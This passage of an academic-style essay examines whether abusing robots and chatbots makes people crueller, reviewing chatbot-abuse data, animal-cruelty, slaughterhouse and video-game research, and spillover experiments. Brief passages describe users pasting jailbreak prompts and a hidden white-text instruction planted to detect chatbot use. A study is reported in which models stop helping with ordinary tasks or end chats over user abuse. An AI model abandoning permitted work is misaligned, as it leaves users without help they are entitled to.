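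That figure includes much that isn't cruel. About half of the genuine cases from the phrase search were attempts to pressure the chatbot or to get sexual content from it. Many users had pasted in a stock prompt for getting round its safety rules, which is misuse but hardly an insult. So real insults and threats would make up well under 1 per cent of messages.

The estimate could also be much too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, broadly defined. If those messages were typical, the methods missed far more cases than they caught. People who visit a website to test chatbots may also behave quite differently from people who use them at work.

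The moderation software flagged harassment in 0.5 per cent of conversations with the least abused model and 7.2 per cent with the most abused. Most of this difference was already present in users' opening messages, before the chatbot had replied. Some models therefore seem to attract users who are abusive, or who want to test them with abuse, even when nothing in the models' replies has provoked it.

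Insults and threats, by contrast, became more common as a session went on. Users were also more likely to turn hostile just after the chatbot had apologised. Chatbots usually apologise when they have made a mistake or the user has already complained, so the apology itself may not be what annoys users. Much of this hostility looks like frustration with a device that keeps failing. Sweeney's point that people hit laptops without learning to hit one another seems to apply well to these users.

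It applies less well to companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or romantic partners. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation software to study conversations with such chatbots. Extreme sexual and violent language from users rose sharply from early 2023, and harassment rose soon afterwards. Users started most of the harmful exchanges. The chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the sudden outbursts of sexual or violent language and about 45 per cent of the outbursts of harassment.

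The researchers warn that such exchanges can make abuse seem normal elsewhere, but these figures don't test that and may not even measure abuse of the chatbot. Zeng and colleagues looked at messages that the moderation software flagged as harassment but the phrase search did not, and found that only 8 per cent were aimed at the assistant. In the rest, users mostly wanted it to write something toxic. Some of the violent language in companion chats is probably role-play too. Sparrow would still criticise a user who enjoyed acting out cruelty with a compliant partner, but a moderation score can't distinguish that user from someone writing a crime story.

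### How the abusers treated people afterwards

None of these studies and reports, including those on the Osaka children and the man in Los Angeles, shows how the abusers later treated other people.

Even a follow-up would need a comparison group. Suppose a researcher had asked the 23 children's teachers and learned that six of the children had hit a classmate during the year. That might be more or fewer than usual for their age. The researcher would need the same information about children who had met the robot and left it alone. If only two out of 23 of those children had hit a classmate, that would be some evidence for the diagnostic claim that kicking a robot is a warning sign.

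It still wouldn't establish the brutalization claim, which requires random assignment. The researchers could have done this by switching on the robot's escape program on randomly chosen days. Children who visited on those days would have had fewer chances to abuse the robot, whatever their temperament, and the researchers could have compared their later behaviour with that of the other visitors. But one afternoon at a mall would probably have too small an effect to detect, and experiments on whether rudeness to machines carries over to people use more direct methods.

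Observations like these are still useful to a legislator considering Darling's proposal. If hardly anyone beat robots, a ban would prevent little harm even if the brutalization claim were true. Most of the abuse in Osaka happened when no adults were nearby, so a security guard might have prevented more of it than a statute would, especially since the offenders were five to nine years old.

### Saying "please" to Alexa

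Companies have responded to the way people talk to machines by rewarding politeness. Amazon (2018) announced Magic Word, part of a free set of parental controls for its voice assistant Alexa, which gives children "positive reinforcement" when they say "please" while asking a question. Later that year, Google introduced Pretty Please for its own assistant. Rincon (2018) explains in *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* that users who say "please" or "thank you" will often get a reply such as "Thanks for asking so nicely." Google wanted to encourage good manners in the whole family, "adults included".

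Parents had worried that children who gave orders to a speaker all day would become demanding with everyone else. The website Inverse describes Google's feature partly as a response to this concern. The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reports that many psychologists thought the danger smaller than parents supposed. In any case, Amazon had a commercial reason to reassure parents, since it launched a $79.99 speaker for children in the same announcement.

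The duty behind these features is indirect. Parents owe it to their children to teach them manners, and arguably owe it to the people their children will deal with later. Neither company suggests that anyone owes politeness to the device. The reasoning is a mild version of Kant's, with rudeness in place of cruelty, and it also depends on the claim that such habits carry over to how we treat people. If children can easily learn to order Alexa about and still be polite to people, they don't need Magic Word.

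### Letting Claude end a conversation

Anthropic gave a different reason for letting two of its language models end some conversations. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the company developed this ability primarily as part of its work on potential AI welfare. The models may use it in Anthropic's consumer chat apps when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several failed attempts to redirect the conversation, or when a user asks them to end the chat.

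In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. The requests included sexual content involving minors and help with terrorism, so the tests are better evidence about harmful requests than about insults. They are also weak evidence of feeling, because a model trained on human writing can produce a distressed person's words without being distressed. Anthropic acknowledges that it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

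If Claude has moral status, people could owe it a direct duty not to abuse it. Anthropic is acting on that possibility, much as someone might refuse to kick a robot dog that had a one in a hundred chance of feeling the kick. A small chance can be reason enough for a precaution that has few drawbacks, and the company describes this one as low-cost. It adds that the feature is also relevant to alignment and safeguards, which are reasons that concern people and would remain even if Claude certainly felt nothing.

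The protection is limited, because a user whose conversation Claude has ended can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, putting people's safety ahead of the model's possible welfare.

Chatbots can also withdraw by saying that they won't continue. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight models scripted conversations in which a user asks for ordinary help, such as fixing some code, and becomes more abusive with each message. After the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro said the conversation was over, with no offer to resume, in 24 of 48 conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15 and Claude Fable 5 in none.

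Claude Fable 5 usually stopped working on the task but said it was still willing to help. It objected to the user's tone in 47 of the 48 conversations, while Gemini never mentioned it. Guey and colleagues studied only the text of the replies, so their results don't show how often Claude closes chats, which it can do in Anthropic's own apps. If the aim is to spare a model that might be suffering, ending the chat without comment is enough. For the aim behind Magic Word, an objection seems more useful, because the user at least learns what he did wrong.

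## Evidence from animal cruelty, slaughterhouses and violent video games

No follow-up studies show whether people who beat robots become crueler to humans, so both sides borrow evidence from older disputes. Those who fear this effect cite animal abusers who also attack people, while sceptics cite the many people who regularly play violent video games and never hurt anyone. Slaughterhouse workers are relevant to both sides, since Kant thought that butchers' work hardened them and Carruthers doubted it.

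### Whether animal abusers graduate to people

Criminologists call the story in Hogarth's engravings the graduation hypothesis. As *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* describes it, young offenders try out violence on animals, become desensitized, and carry both the skill and the desensitization into violence against people. The hypothesis adds an order of events to the brutalization claim. In 1963 the psychiatrist John Macdonald proposed that hurting small animals, setting fires and wetting the bed were forerunners of extreme cruelty to people. The idea survived even though, five years later, he compared violent psychiatric patients with non-violent ones and couldn't confirm that the violent patients were more likely to have abused animals.

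The main rival to the view that cruelty to animals leads to other crimes treats it as one part of a general pattern of antisocial behaviour. Dog fighting, for example, tends to go with gangs, drugs and illegal weapons. A young man who fights dogs may well carry a gun, but it would be odd to say that dog fighting led him to carry it. Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, also considers whether an earlier way of life leads to both the cruelty and the crime.

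If the graduation hypothesis is right, people who hurt both animals and other people will have hurt animals first, and cruelty to animals will predict violence better than it predicts theft or drug offences. If cruelty is just one part of a general pattern of antisocial behaviour, we have no reason to expect either result.

Arnold Arluke and his colleagues tested both predictions in 1999 by comparing the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for animal abuse in Massachusetts with those of 153 matched neighbours. The abusers were about five times as likely to have committed violent crimes, but also about four times as likely to have committed property crimes and about three times as likely to have a record for drugs or disorderly conduct. The difference was a little larger for violence than for other crimes, but by much less than one would expect if hurting animals specifically trained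 people to hurt other people. *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* reports that the abusers' offences against animals were no more likely to come before their other offences than after them.

The result about order is weaker than it seems because court records give the date of a prosecution, not of the first act of cruelty. A man prosecuted at 30 for beating a dog may have been tormenting cats since he was eight. *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* also lists several studies in which the cruelty came first. But that order doesn't show that cruelty caused the violence. Even if both had the same cause, the cruelty would usually come first, because a small child can hurt a hamster years before he is strong enough to commit an assault that the police would record.

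The question about types of crime is easier to test. A 2013 meta-analysis of 14 comparisons between violent and non-violent prisoners and patients found that the violent ones were significantly more likely to have a history of animal cruelty, but the two groups also differed in other ways that might explain this. The same paper combined five other studies and found that, in male and mixed-sex samples, animal cruelty was as closely related to non-violent offending as to violent offending. Later research that followed young people over time found the same pattern. Losing sympathy for others might make someone more willing to steal from them, but Kant's psychology gives no obvious reason why it would also make him take more drugs.

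Cruelty to animals may still affect the person who commits it. It could make a violent boy somewhat more violent, and studies of this kind would have trouble separating that effect from those of his upbringing and friends. But the evidence doesn't favour graduation as the usual path. Even the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaigning group with an interest in the idea, acknowledges in *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) that most research treats animal cruelty as one of several kinds of antisocial behaviour that a person may engage in at the same time or over a lifetime.

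The group still advises people to take animal abuse as a warning that others in the household may be unsafe, and this advice is better supported. If the police find a starved and beaten dog, they have a reason to ask about the children, regardless of whether the owner became violent by beating the dog or was violent already. Schweiger (2026), in *From Childhood to Early Adulthood*, describes growing evidence that animal cruelty may be an early indicator of violence toward people.

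How good a sign of violence animal abuse is depends on how common violence is. Suppose that 4 in every 100 neighbours have a record of violence, and that animal abusers are five times as likely to have one. Then 20 in every 100 abusers have a record, and 80 don't. Most violent offenders also report no animal abuse, so the sign misses them. The correlation supports the diagnostic claim well enough to justify a visit from a social worker, but it is a poor reason to treat every child who pulls a cat's tail as a future murderer.

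### Slaughterhouses and crime

Slaughterhouse workers are a better test of what killing animals does to someone than people who torture animals for fun, because most of them simply need a job, while the torturers were probably unusual before they started. In *From Animal Abuse to Interhuman Violence?* (2004), the criminologist Piers Beirne argues that researchers looking for a link between animal abuse and violence against people should study institutions where harming animals is routine and socially acceptable, such as slaughterhouses, as well as the lives of individual abusers.

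Upton Sinclair had suggested the same link a century earlier in *The Jungle*, his novel about the Chicago stockyards, where he wrote that men who crack the heads of animals all day get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) tested whether crime rose in a county when the number of slaughterhouse workers did, using data from 581 rural American counties between 1994 and 2002. They controlled for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. They also compared each county with itself in other years, so lasting differences between counties, such as location, could not produce the result.

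They report the change in crime for each additional worker. For an average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, their estimates work out as follows:

| Outcome | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 8% more | 11% fewer |
| Arrests for violent crime | 4% more | 10% fewer |
| Arrests for murder | No clear change | No clear change |
| Arrests for rape | No clear change | 6% more |
| Rapes reported to the police | No clear change | 11% fewer |

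Violent crime shows a clear increase in the first period and a clear decrease in the second. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this reversal to a change in the official figures, which from 1998 included small businesses that slaughter animals for their owners' own use. But adding many tiny, irrelevant businesses should push the estimate toward zero, not reverse it. They also suggest that small local businesses may be good for a community, which is possible, but they didn't test it.

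The figures for rape are just as hard to interpret. If slaughterhouses led to more rapes, one would expect more reports as well as more arrests, unless victims became less willing to go to the police. The arrests may partly reflect how the police worked.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also combined nine types of arrest into a single scale. An average slaughterhouse raised the score from about 69 to 72 over the full period, while the total for all arrests fell. They stress that 7,500 slaughterhouse workers would more than double the score, but that was the largest number recorded in any county, and more than half of the yearly county figures showed no slaughterhouse workers.

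The study's best feature is its comparison with other industries. Slaughterhouse jobs are badly paid, dangerous and repetitive, and immigrants do many of them, so any of these factors might explain a rise in crime. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore also looked at steel forging, truck-trailer manufacturing, metal stamping, sign-making and industrial laundries. None of these industries had a statistically significant effect on the arrest scale, and the researchers concluded that there is something special about slaughter.

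The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The estimated effect of one more laundry worker on the arrest scale was more than six times that of one more slaughterhouse worker, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. That lack of significance doesn't show that laundries have no effect on arrests, so it can't show that slaughterhouses have a larger one.

The economists Artz, Orazem and Otto (2005) studied many of the same kinds of places and found that growth in the meat industry had no significant effect on violent or property crime. If anything, their estimates pointed to slower growth in crime. Their paper, *Measuring the Impact of Meat Packing and Processing Facilities*, compared 858 rural counties in the Midwest between 1990 and 2000, weighting the counties without meat plants so that, as a group, they resembled the counties with them. The figures cover plants that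 only process meat as well as slaughterhouses, but the result was much the same for slaughtering alone. The National Pork Producers Council paid for part of the research, which is a reason to look at it carefully but not to dismiss it. Artz, Orazem and Otto (2007) extended the study to 23 states in the published version and again found little impact on crime.

Researchers disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Artz, Jackson and Orazem (2010), in *Is It a Jungle Out There?*, point out that crime may rise after a meat plant opens because it is rising everywhere. In an example from the 2005 paper, violent crime in Louisa County, Iowa, which had a plant, rose by 56 per cent during the 1980s, and residents of such places complained. But it rose by 49 per cent across the state, and by an average of 168 per cent in seven counties that had lost their plants.

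*The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities*, a study of 248 rural counties, found larger differences. According to a review by Slade and Alleyne (2021), *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, counties with slaughterhouses had 22 per cent more arrests overall and 166 per cent more for rape, but there was no clear difference for murder or violent crime. The county study used figures from a single year, so it couldn't compare a county before and after a slaughterhouse opened. Towns that accept a slaughterhouse may have had more crime already.

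Nozick asked whether butchers commit more murders. None of the county studies that counted murders separately found that slaughterhouses clearly increase them, but this only weakly supports the answer he expected, because murder is rare. A typical county in Fitzgerald's study had only about 9,000 people and might go years without a murder, so a modest increase would be very hard to detect. County figures also don't show who committed the crimes, as Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge. If a slaughterhouse brings a thousand strangers to a small town, the extra people arrested could be bartenders, drug dealers or unemployed locals rather than slaughterhouse workers.

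### What the work does to the workers

Research on the workers themselves bears more directly on Kant's question, though most of it is about their mental health. Slade and Alleyne reviewed 14 studies and found that slaughterhouse workers generally have more depression and anxiety than other people. In one American study, 48 per cent of women who processed poultry had symptoms of depression, compared with 20 per cent of working women in general.

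In interviews, 13 South African slaughterers described shock, guilt and shame after their first kill, and some had recurring nightmares. To keep going, some relied on their families or their religion. Others detached themselves from their feelings, drank, or became violent, usually at home. These accounts resemble what Kant feared, since the men learned to suppress a natural reaction and some then treated people worse. But trauma, exhaustion and alcohol could each make a man violent at home without any general loss of sympathy. If nightmares about dying animals are the cause, we can learn little from these accounts about robots, which don't die.

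A more direct survey of aggression found that 26 Australian meatworkers scored much higher than farmers for physical aggression and hostility, at levels similar to those of prisoners. Combined, meatworkers and farmers were no more prone to aggression than a control group, according to Faunalytics' *Attitudes Toward Animals And Propensity For Aggression*. The gap between the two groups would fit the idea that killing animals is more closely linked to aggression than keeping them for meat, although workers who handled carcasses scored higher than those on the kill floor. With 26 people spread over several jobs, a couple of bad-tempered individuals could produce that ranking.

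Slade and Alleyne conclude that nobody can yet say whether the work causes these problems or attracts people who already have them. For example, a man with a criminal record may take a slaughterhouse job because few other employers will hire him. Slade and Alleyne recommend following new workers for years alongside similar people from the same neighbourhoods. This would provide much better evidence than we have now, though it wouldn't be a randomized experiment.

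Carruthers predicted that technicians and farmhands could become indifferent to animal pain without becoming less kind to people. The county studies don't test this prediction because none of them measured sympathy.

### Violent video games

Researchers can't ethically tell volunteers to torture dogs, but they can ask them to play a violent game. Of the three subjects, violent games therefore have the best experiments, though researchers have argued about the results for decades.

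In 2015, an American Psychological Association task force found a consistent relation between violent games and more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, along with less empathy and less sensitivity to aggression, according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). The loss of empathy would have interested Kant most. However, the task force said there was too little evidence to judge whether the link extended to criminal violence.

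Politicians and journalists nevertheless cited the report as proof that games cause mass shootings. International Business Times' *Do Video Games Cause Violence?* explains that this was partly why the APA reviewed the report. In 2020 the APA issued a new resolution, stating that there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour. But it kept a weaker claim, quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, that violent games have a "small, reliable association" with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing.

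Many reports of the resolution mentioned only one of these two statements, but the statements are compatible. Psychologists use "aggression" for almost any attempt to hurt or upset someone, including an insult, and reserve "violence" for serious physical harm. Laboratory studies of aggression often measure how loud a blast of noise a volunteer gives a stranger, or how much hot sauce the volunteer puts in the stranger's food. Someone could give a slightly louder blast or add a little more hot sauce after playing a violent game and never come close to committing a crime.

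Other researchers doubt even the weaker claim. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson and his colleagues reanalysed the task force's studies in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*. They found no clear link between violent games and aggression in children, and Ferguson said the evidence had never been good enough to support the 2015 conclusions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*.

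The two camps report similar numbers but interpret them differently. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. After adjusting for how aggressive the children were at the start and for other differences, they found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a coefficient of about 0.08. They took this as evidence that the games make children more aggressive. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson combined 28 such studies and found a coefficient of about 0.06, which they considered too small to matter.

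A coefficient of 0.08 means that a teenager who plays violent games one standard deviation more than another is likely to score 0.08 standard deviations higher for aggression later. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that is a score of 50.8 instead of 50, a difference no parent would notice. A difference this small could also easily come from something the researchers didn't measure, such as how closely parents supervise their children.

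A small average effect could still matter at the extremes. If people become violent when they score very high for aggression, and games raise everyone's score by 0.08 standard deviations, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 1.35 to about 1.75 in a thousand, an increase of almost a third. This calculation assumes that games affect the most aggressive people as much as everyone else, and that a stabbing differs from a shove only in degree. Both assumptions are doubtful, and supporting them would require evidence from actual violence, which the APA found insufficient.

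Preregistered research has mostly strengthened the sceptics' case. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published one such study of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They asked the teenagers which games they had played, used official age ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked the teenagers' carers about aggressive behaviour. They found no association between violent games and aggression. Because carers reported the aggression, the players' opinions of themselves couldn't create a link. But the survey covered only one point in time, so it couldn't rule out a slow effect over many years.

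In *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that the APA's statement is reasonable when read carefully, but complains that such statements can confuse the public. The complaint is fair because "insufficient evidence" is easy to misread as proof that games are harmless. Still, after so much research, ordinary play probably has at most a small effect on ordinary players.

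### How closely these cases resemble hurting a robot

Each comparison shares some features with regularly mistreating a social robot and leaves out others.

| Feature | Animal cruelty | Slaughterhouse work | Violent games | Beating a social robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical body to hit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A victim that suffers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The person thinks it can suffer | Usually | Usually | No | Adults mostly don't, some children do |
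| Repetition | Varies | All day, often for years | Often daily | Rare so far |
| Usual motive | Anger, control or enjoyment | Wages | Entertainment | Curiosity, frustration, protest or enjoyment |

An adult who abuses a robot, knowing that it feels nothing, seems most like someone playing a violent game. The player also acts out violence for fun against something that appears to suffer, knowing that nobody is hurt. If games have little effect because players know this, as Sweeney's account would suggest, the same knowledge should protect the robot's owner.

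Evidence that violent video games have little effect on players doesn't settle how cruelty toward robots affects people, mainly because robots have physical bodies. A player only presses a button, while someone who beats a robot has to swing his arm at a thing that shakes and whimpers in front of him. People react more strongly to physical objects than to images on a screen, so he has a stronger reaction to suppress. Experiments with games may therefore underestimate the effects of cruelty toward robots, though nobody knows by how much.

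About half of the young children interviewed after abusing the robot in Osaka thought it found their behaviour stressful or painful. A child who believes this and keeps kicking is, as far as he knows, being cruel, so research on children who hurt animals is more relevant to him than research on gamers. That research would suggest finding out what else is going on in his life, but it wouldn't show that abusing the robot was making him worse.

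Slaughterhouses are the most useful comparison for repetition. A worker on the kill floor takes part in more killing in a week than a robot's owner could act out in years, and the animals are real. If this has no consistent effect on violent crime, an occasional kick at a machine seems unlikely to have a large one. But the worker isn't trying to make anything suffer. Carruthers would say that this motive protects him, unlike the motive of someone who beats a robot because he enjoys its cries. People who hurt animals for pleasure are closer to the robot's abuser in motive, but the evidence about them is only correlational.

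Advocates of the indirect argument therefore can't extend the brutalization claim to robots as if it were proved for animals. It remains unproved even for animals, where people have a stronger reaction to suppress and are usually right to believe that the victim suffers. Flattery, for example, can reply that his argument requires only a higher likelihood of treating humans badly, which includes being rude or callous. Small effects on aggression would then be enough to make the premise true. But such effects would also count against many competitive sports and hobbies that provoke bad temper, and they would be only a weak reason in every case.

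The diagnostic claim has better support, but it doesn't automatically extend to robots either. Cruelty to a dog is a warning sign largely because it shows that someone is willing to cause what he believes is real pain. A man who smashes a delivery robot to protest against its owner, or to see what is inside, hasn't shown that. Darling suggested that reports of robot abuse might point to deeper problems in a household, as reports of animal abuse can. Testing this would require repeating Arluke's comparison with people who had beaten robots and neighbours who hadn't. Until then, a police officer who finds a battered dog has good reason to ask about the children, but he would need to know why somebody hit a robot before deciding whether to do the same.

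## Experiments on whether conduct toward machines changes conduct toward people

In 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Since then, several teams have published randomized experiments on spillover, a change in how someone treats or judges people caused by an earlier interaction with a machine. They have repeatedly found spillover, usually as a small effect within minutes of the interaction. But most of the experiments didn't test whether treating a machine badly causes spillover, because they didn't vary how people treated the machine.

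Getting people to mistreat a machine is harder than changing how the machine behaves or telling some participants that their partner is a machine and others that it is a person. The easier experiments can show that machines affect how people treat one another, but not that cruelty to machines has that effect.

| What participants did first | What the researchers varied | What they measured afterwards |
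|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to improve its work | How participants treated the machine | The tone of an email to a subordinate |
| Wrote a funny caption with a partner | Whether the partner seemed to be a machine | A rating of someone else's caption |
| Played a cooperation game with a partner | Whether the partner seemed to be a machine, and how it played | Cooperation with a real person |
| Received an unfair share of money or work | Whether a machine or a person was unfair | Willingness to punish an unfair person |
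| Watched or read about a machine | How much feeling it seemed to have | Regard for people, and support for treating workers badly |

### Blaming ChatGPT and then writing to Jamie

Of these researchers, only Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, told people how to treat the machine. They recruited 200 workplace supervisors in the United States and randomly assigned each one to express anger, blame or praise toward ChatGPT, or to stay neutral.

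Participants imagined working for a toy company whose new product had led to health complaints. They asked ChatGPT for a public statement, then twice asked it to improve the statement, using their assigned tone. People in the blame group told ChatGPT it should be ashamed of its answers, and people in the praise group told it to feel proud of them. Participants then asked whether the company should warn its customers, at the risk of collapsing and losing 200 jobs, and pressed ChatGPT twice more to revise its advice.

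Afterwards, participants had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical test of a new product. The researchers asked them to write as they really would, without AI. To catch cheating, the researchers hid an instruction in white type to use the word "oblivious", which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read if someone pasted the text in. They discarded the 19 replies that contained the word. Two raters who didn't know the writers' groups then scored the emails from 1 to 5.

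The blame group's emails averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for the praise group's. The blame group also scored higher for hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for email length.

The paper doesn't give d for these differences, but the averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate it. The standard deviations for negative emotion were 1.47 and 0.81. If the two groups were the same size, the combined standard deviation is √((1.47² + 0.81²) / 2), or about 1.19. The averages differ by 0.83, so d is 0.83 / 1.19, or about 0.7, which is between a medium and a large effect.

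The true effect could be much smaller than the measured one. With 151 emails in four groups, each group had about 38 people, and the margin of error puts d anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.2. In a study of this size, d had to be about 0.6 or more to be statistically significant after correction for comparisons among the four groups. If the true d were 0.3, the researchers could have found a significant difference only by overestimating the effect.

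A more serious problem is that the reported difference is between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. Bernays and colleagues had a neutral group, but they don't give its average for the emails or report that it differed significantly from any other group. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them gentler. Kant would have welcomed either result, since he thought kindness to animals maintains kindness to people. But if praise explains the whole difference, the experiment gives no reason to forbid cruelty. Bernays and colleagues also report no significant difference involving the angry group, which is odd if hostility to a machine carries over to people.

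The researchers had to assign the conduct, but this makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who tells ChatGPT to be ashamed because a researcher asked him to isn't being cruel. He may simply reuse the same phrases a few minutes later, since both tasks involve telling someone that a piece of work isn't good enough. Kant worried about people who stifle their sympathy for a suffering animal, but participants probably had little sympathy to stifle when they criticised a press statement.

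Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. For hostility and disappointment, it reports t-values (a measure of how far a difference exceeds what chance would produce) of 3.68 and 3.71, both with a p-value of .013. After the researchers' correction, the p-values should be closer to .002, though the differences are significant either way. It is also unclear whose emails the researchers analysed. They kept 131 participants for the main analysis of ChatGPT's answers, after excluding people who hadn't followed instructions, but they analysed 151 emails. At least 20 of the emails therefore seem to come from people excluded from the main analysis.

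Other inconsistencies concern only ChatGPT's answers. The researchers count 268 answers from one task and 132 from the other, which add up to 400, but they give the total as 389. In the abstract, they report that ChatGPT gave less weight to the company's interests when people were angry, but in the results section they report that this happened when people blamed it. The finding about emails could still be correct, but these inconsistencies are a reason to wait for a replication with more people before relying on it.

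### Knowing that a partner is a machine

People seem to judge others slightly more harshly after dealing with a machine, even if nobody asks them to treat it badly. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) gave participants two and a half minutes to write a funny photo caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants thought they were chatting with an AI and others with a person called Alex. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

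Tey and colleagues recruited 1,261 people for two preregistered experiments. In the first, participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower than the other group did (d = 0.24). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59 per cent of the other group. In the second experiment, d was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they didn't. The first experiment's p-value of .003 is correct only for a one-sided test, but the difference would also be significant under the usual two-sided test.

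Another 946 people found the captions from both groups equally funny, so the AI group hadn't simply got used to better jokes. Participants were more demanding and less warm toward a partner they thought was an AI, but no less polite. Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude carried over to Taylor, but they didn't assign anyone to be demanding, so they can't show that it caused the lower ratings. Alternatively, working with Alex may have put people in a generous mood. A third group who wrote captions alone would have helped to show which group had changed.

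Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, measured how people treated a real person. Their 4,171 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants first played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a person, though a program always made the partner's choices. They then played ten rounds with another participant.

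People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next person they played. In the second of two experiments, their odds of cooperating were 26 per cent lower. For example, if people who thought they had played a human cooperated in 60 rounds out of 100, people who thought they had played a bot would cooperate in about 53.

The drop was much larger in the first experiment, but that experiment had two weaknesses. The researchers paired people from the same condition, so two people who had just faced a selfish bot could play each other. People who had played a bot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random, and the two groups no longer differed in how much they doubted that their partner was real.

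Before the second experiment's first game, participants reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human. This difference statistically explained part of the later drop in cooperation. The result partly fits Kant's view that people who feel less sympathy treat one another worse. But participants reported this lower empathy before they had done anything to the bot, so mistreating it was not the cause.

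Participants took advantage of bots. They were less likely to cooperate with a bot that always cooperated than with a supposed person who did the same, a mild form of mistreatment that they chose freely. Harrell and Traeger controlled for each participant's behavior in the first game and still found that playing a bot reduced later cooperation. This suggests that getting used to exploiting the bot wasn't the whole explanation.

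In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) report two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed human teammates' shared language, what they paid attention to and their social cohesion. The effects appeared whatever the quality of the AI, so the researchers conclude that mere exposure probably caused them. The experiments tested the effects of a machine's presence and did not test whether being kind to it would help.

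### Selfish bots and unfair machines

Harrell and Traeger also varied how the first partner played. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some played "tit for tat", copying the other player's last move. Compared with people whose partner had chosen at random, those who had met a cooperative or tit-for-tat partner started out more cooperative with the next person. Those whose partner had always defected became less cooperative as the second game went on.

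The effects of a good or selfish first partner were about equally strong whether participants thought that partner was a bot or a person. In the second experiment, the benefit of a good partner faded by about halfway through the next game. The harm from a selfish partner appeared by the fourth round and lasted. People can therefore learn bad behaviour from a machine that treats them badly, which is a different risk from becoming cruel by mistreating one.

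*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) studied how people act after a machine treats them unfairly. In four experiments with 2,425 participants, either an AI or a person gave each participant an unfair share of money or work. In a separate decision about other players, participants could then give up some of their own reward to punish one who had behaved selfishly.

Participants were less likely to punish the selfish player if an AI had treated them unfairly than if a person had. In the first experiment, 12 per cent did so after unfair treatment by an AI and 19 per cent after unfair treatment by a person. In the last experiment, which used real rewards, the figures were 64 and 77 per cent. More people punished the selfish player in the later experiments, probably because the researchers had added a fair player who gained from the punishment. The gap between the AI and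 human conditions was about ten percentage points in an experiment run a year before the release of ChatGPT and in one run a year after it.

Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an AI less than a person for the same unfairness. They think this weakens the wish to punish injustice, and that unfair AI may desensitize people to bad behaviour. But dealing with an unfair person may instead have made the other participants angrier and keener to punish someone. Harrell and Traeger point out that none of the participants met a fair or neutral AI, so the results can't separate the effect of an unfair AI from that of dealing with any AI.

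These results count against the idea that people keep their dealings with machines entirely separate from their dealings with humans. Sweeney suggested that knowing a robot can't feel would stop cruelty to it from affecting how people treat one another. Participants who knew they were playing a bot still treated the next person differently because of how the bot had played. But her claim was about people who hurt robots, and neither Harrell and Traeger nor Zhang and colleagues asked anyone to hurt one.

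### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, suggest that a machine can lower people's regard for one another simply by seeming to have feelings. They argue that people see a machine as closer to human when it appears to have emotions, and that this lowers their view of people because they still think the machine has less of a mind than a person. Similarly, thinking about one politician caught in a scandal can make people trust politicians in general less.

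In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and they were also more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 among people who saw the parkour (d ≈ 0.4), though the difference for wristbands alone wasn't significant.

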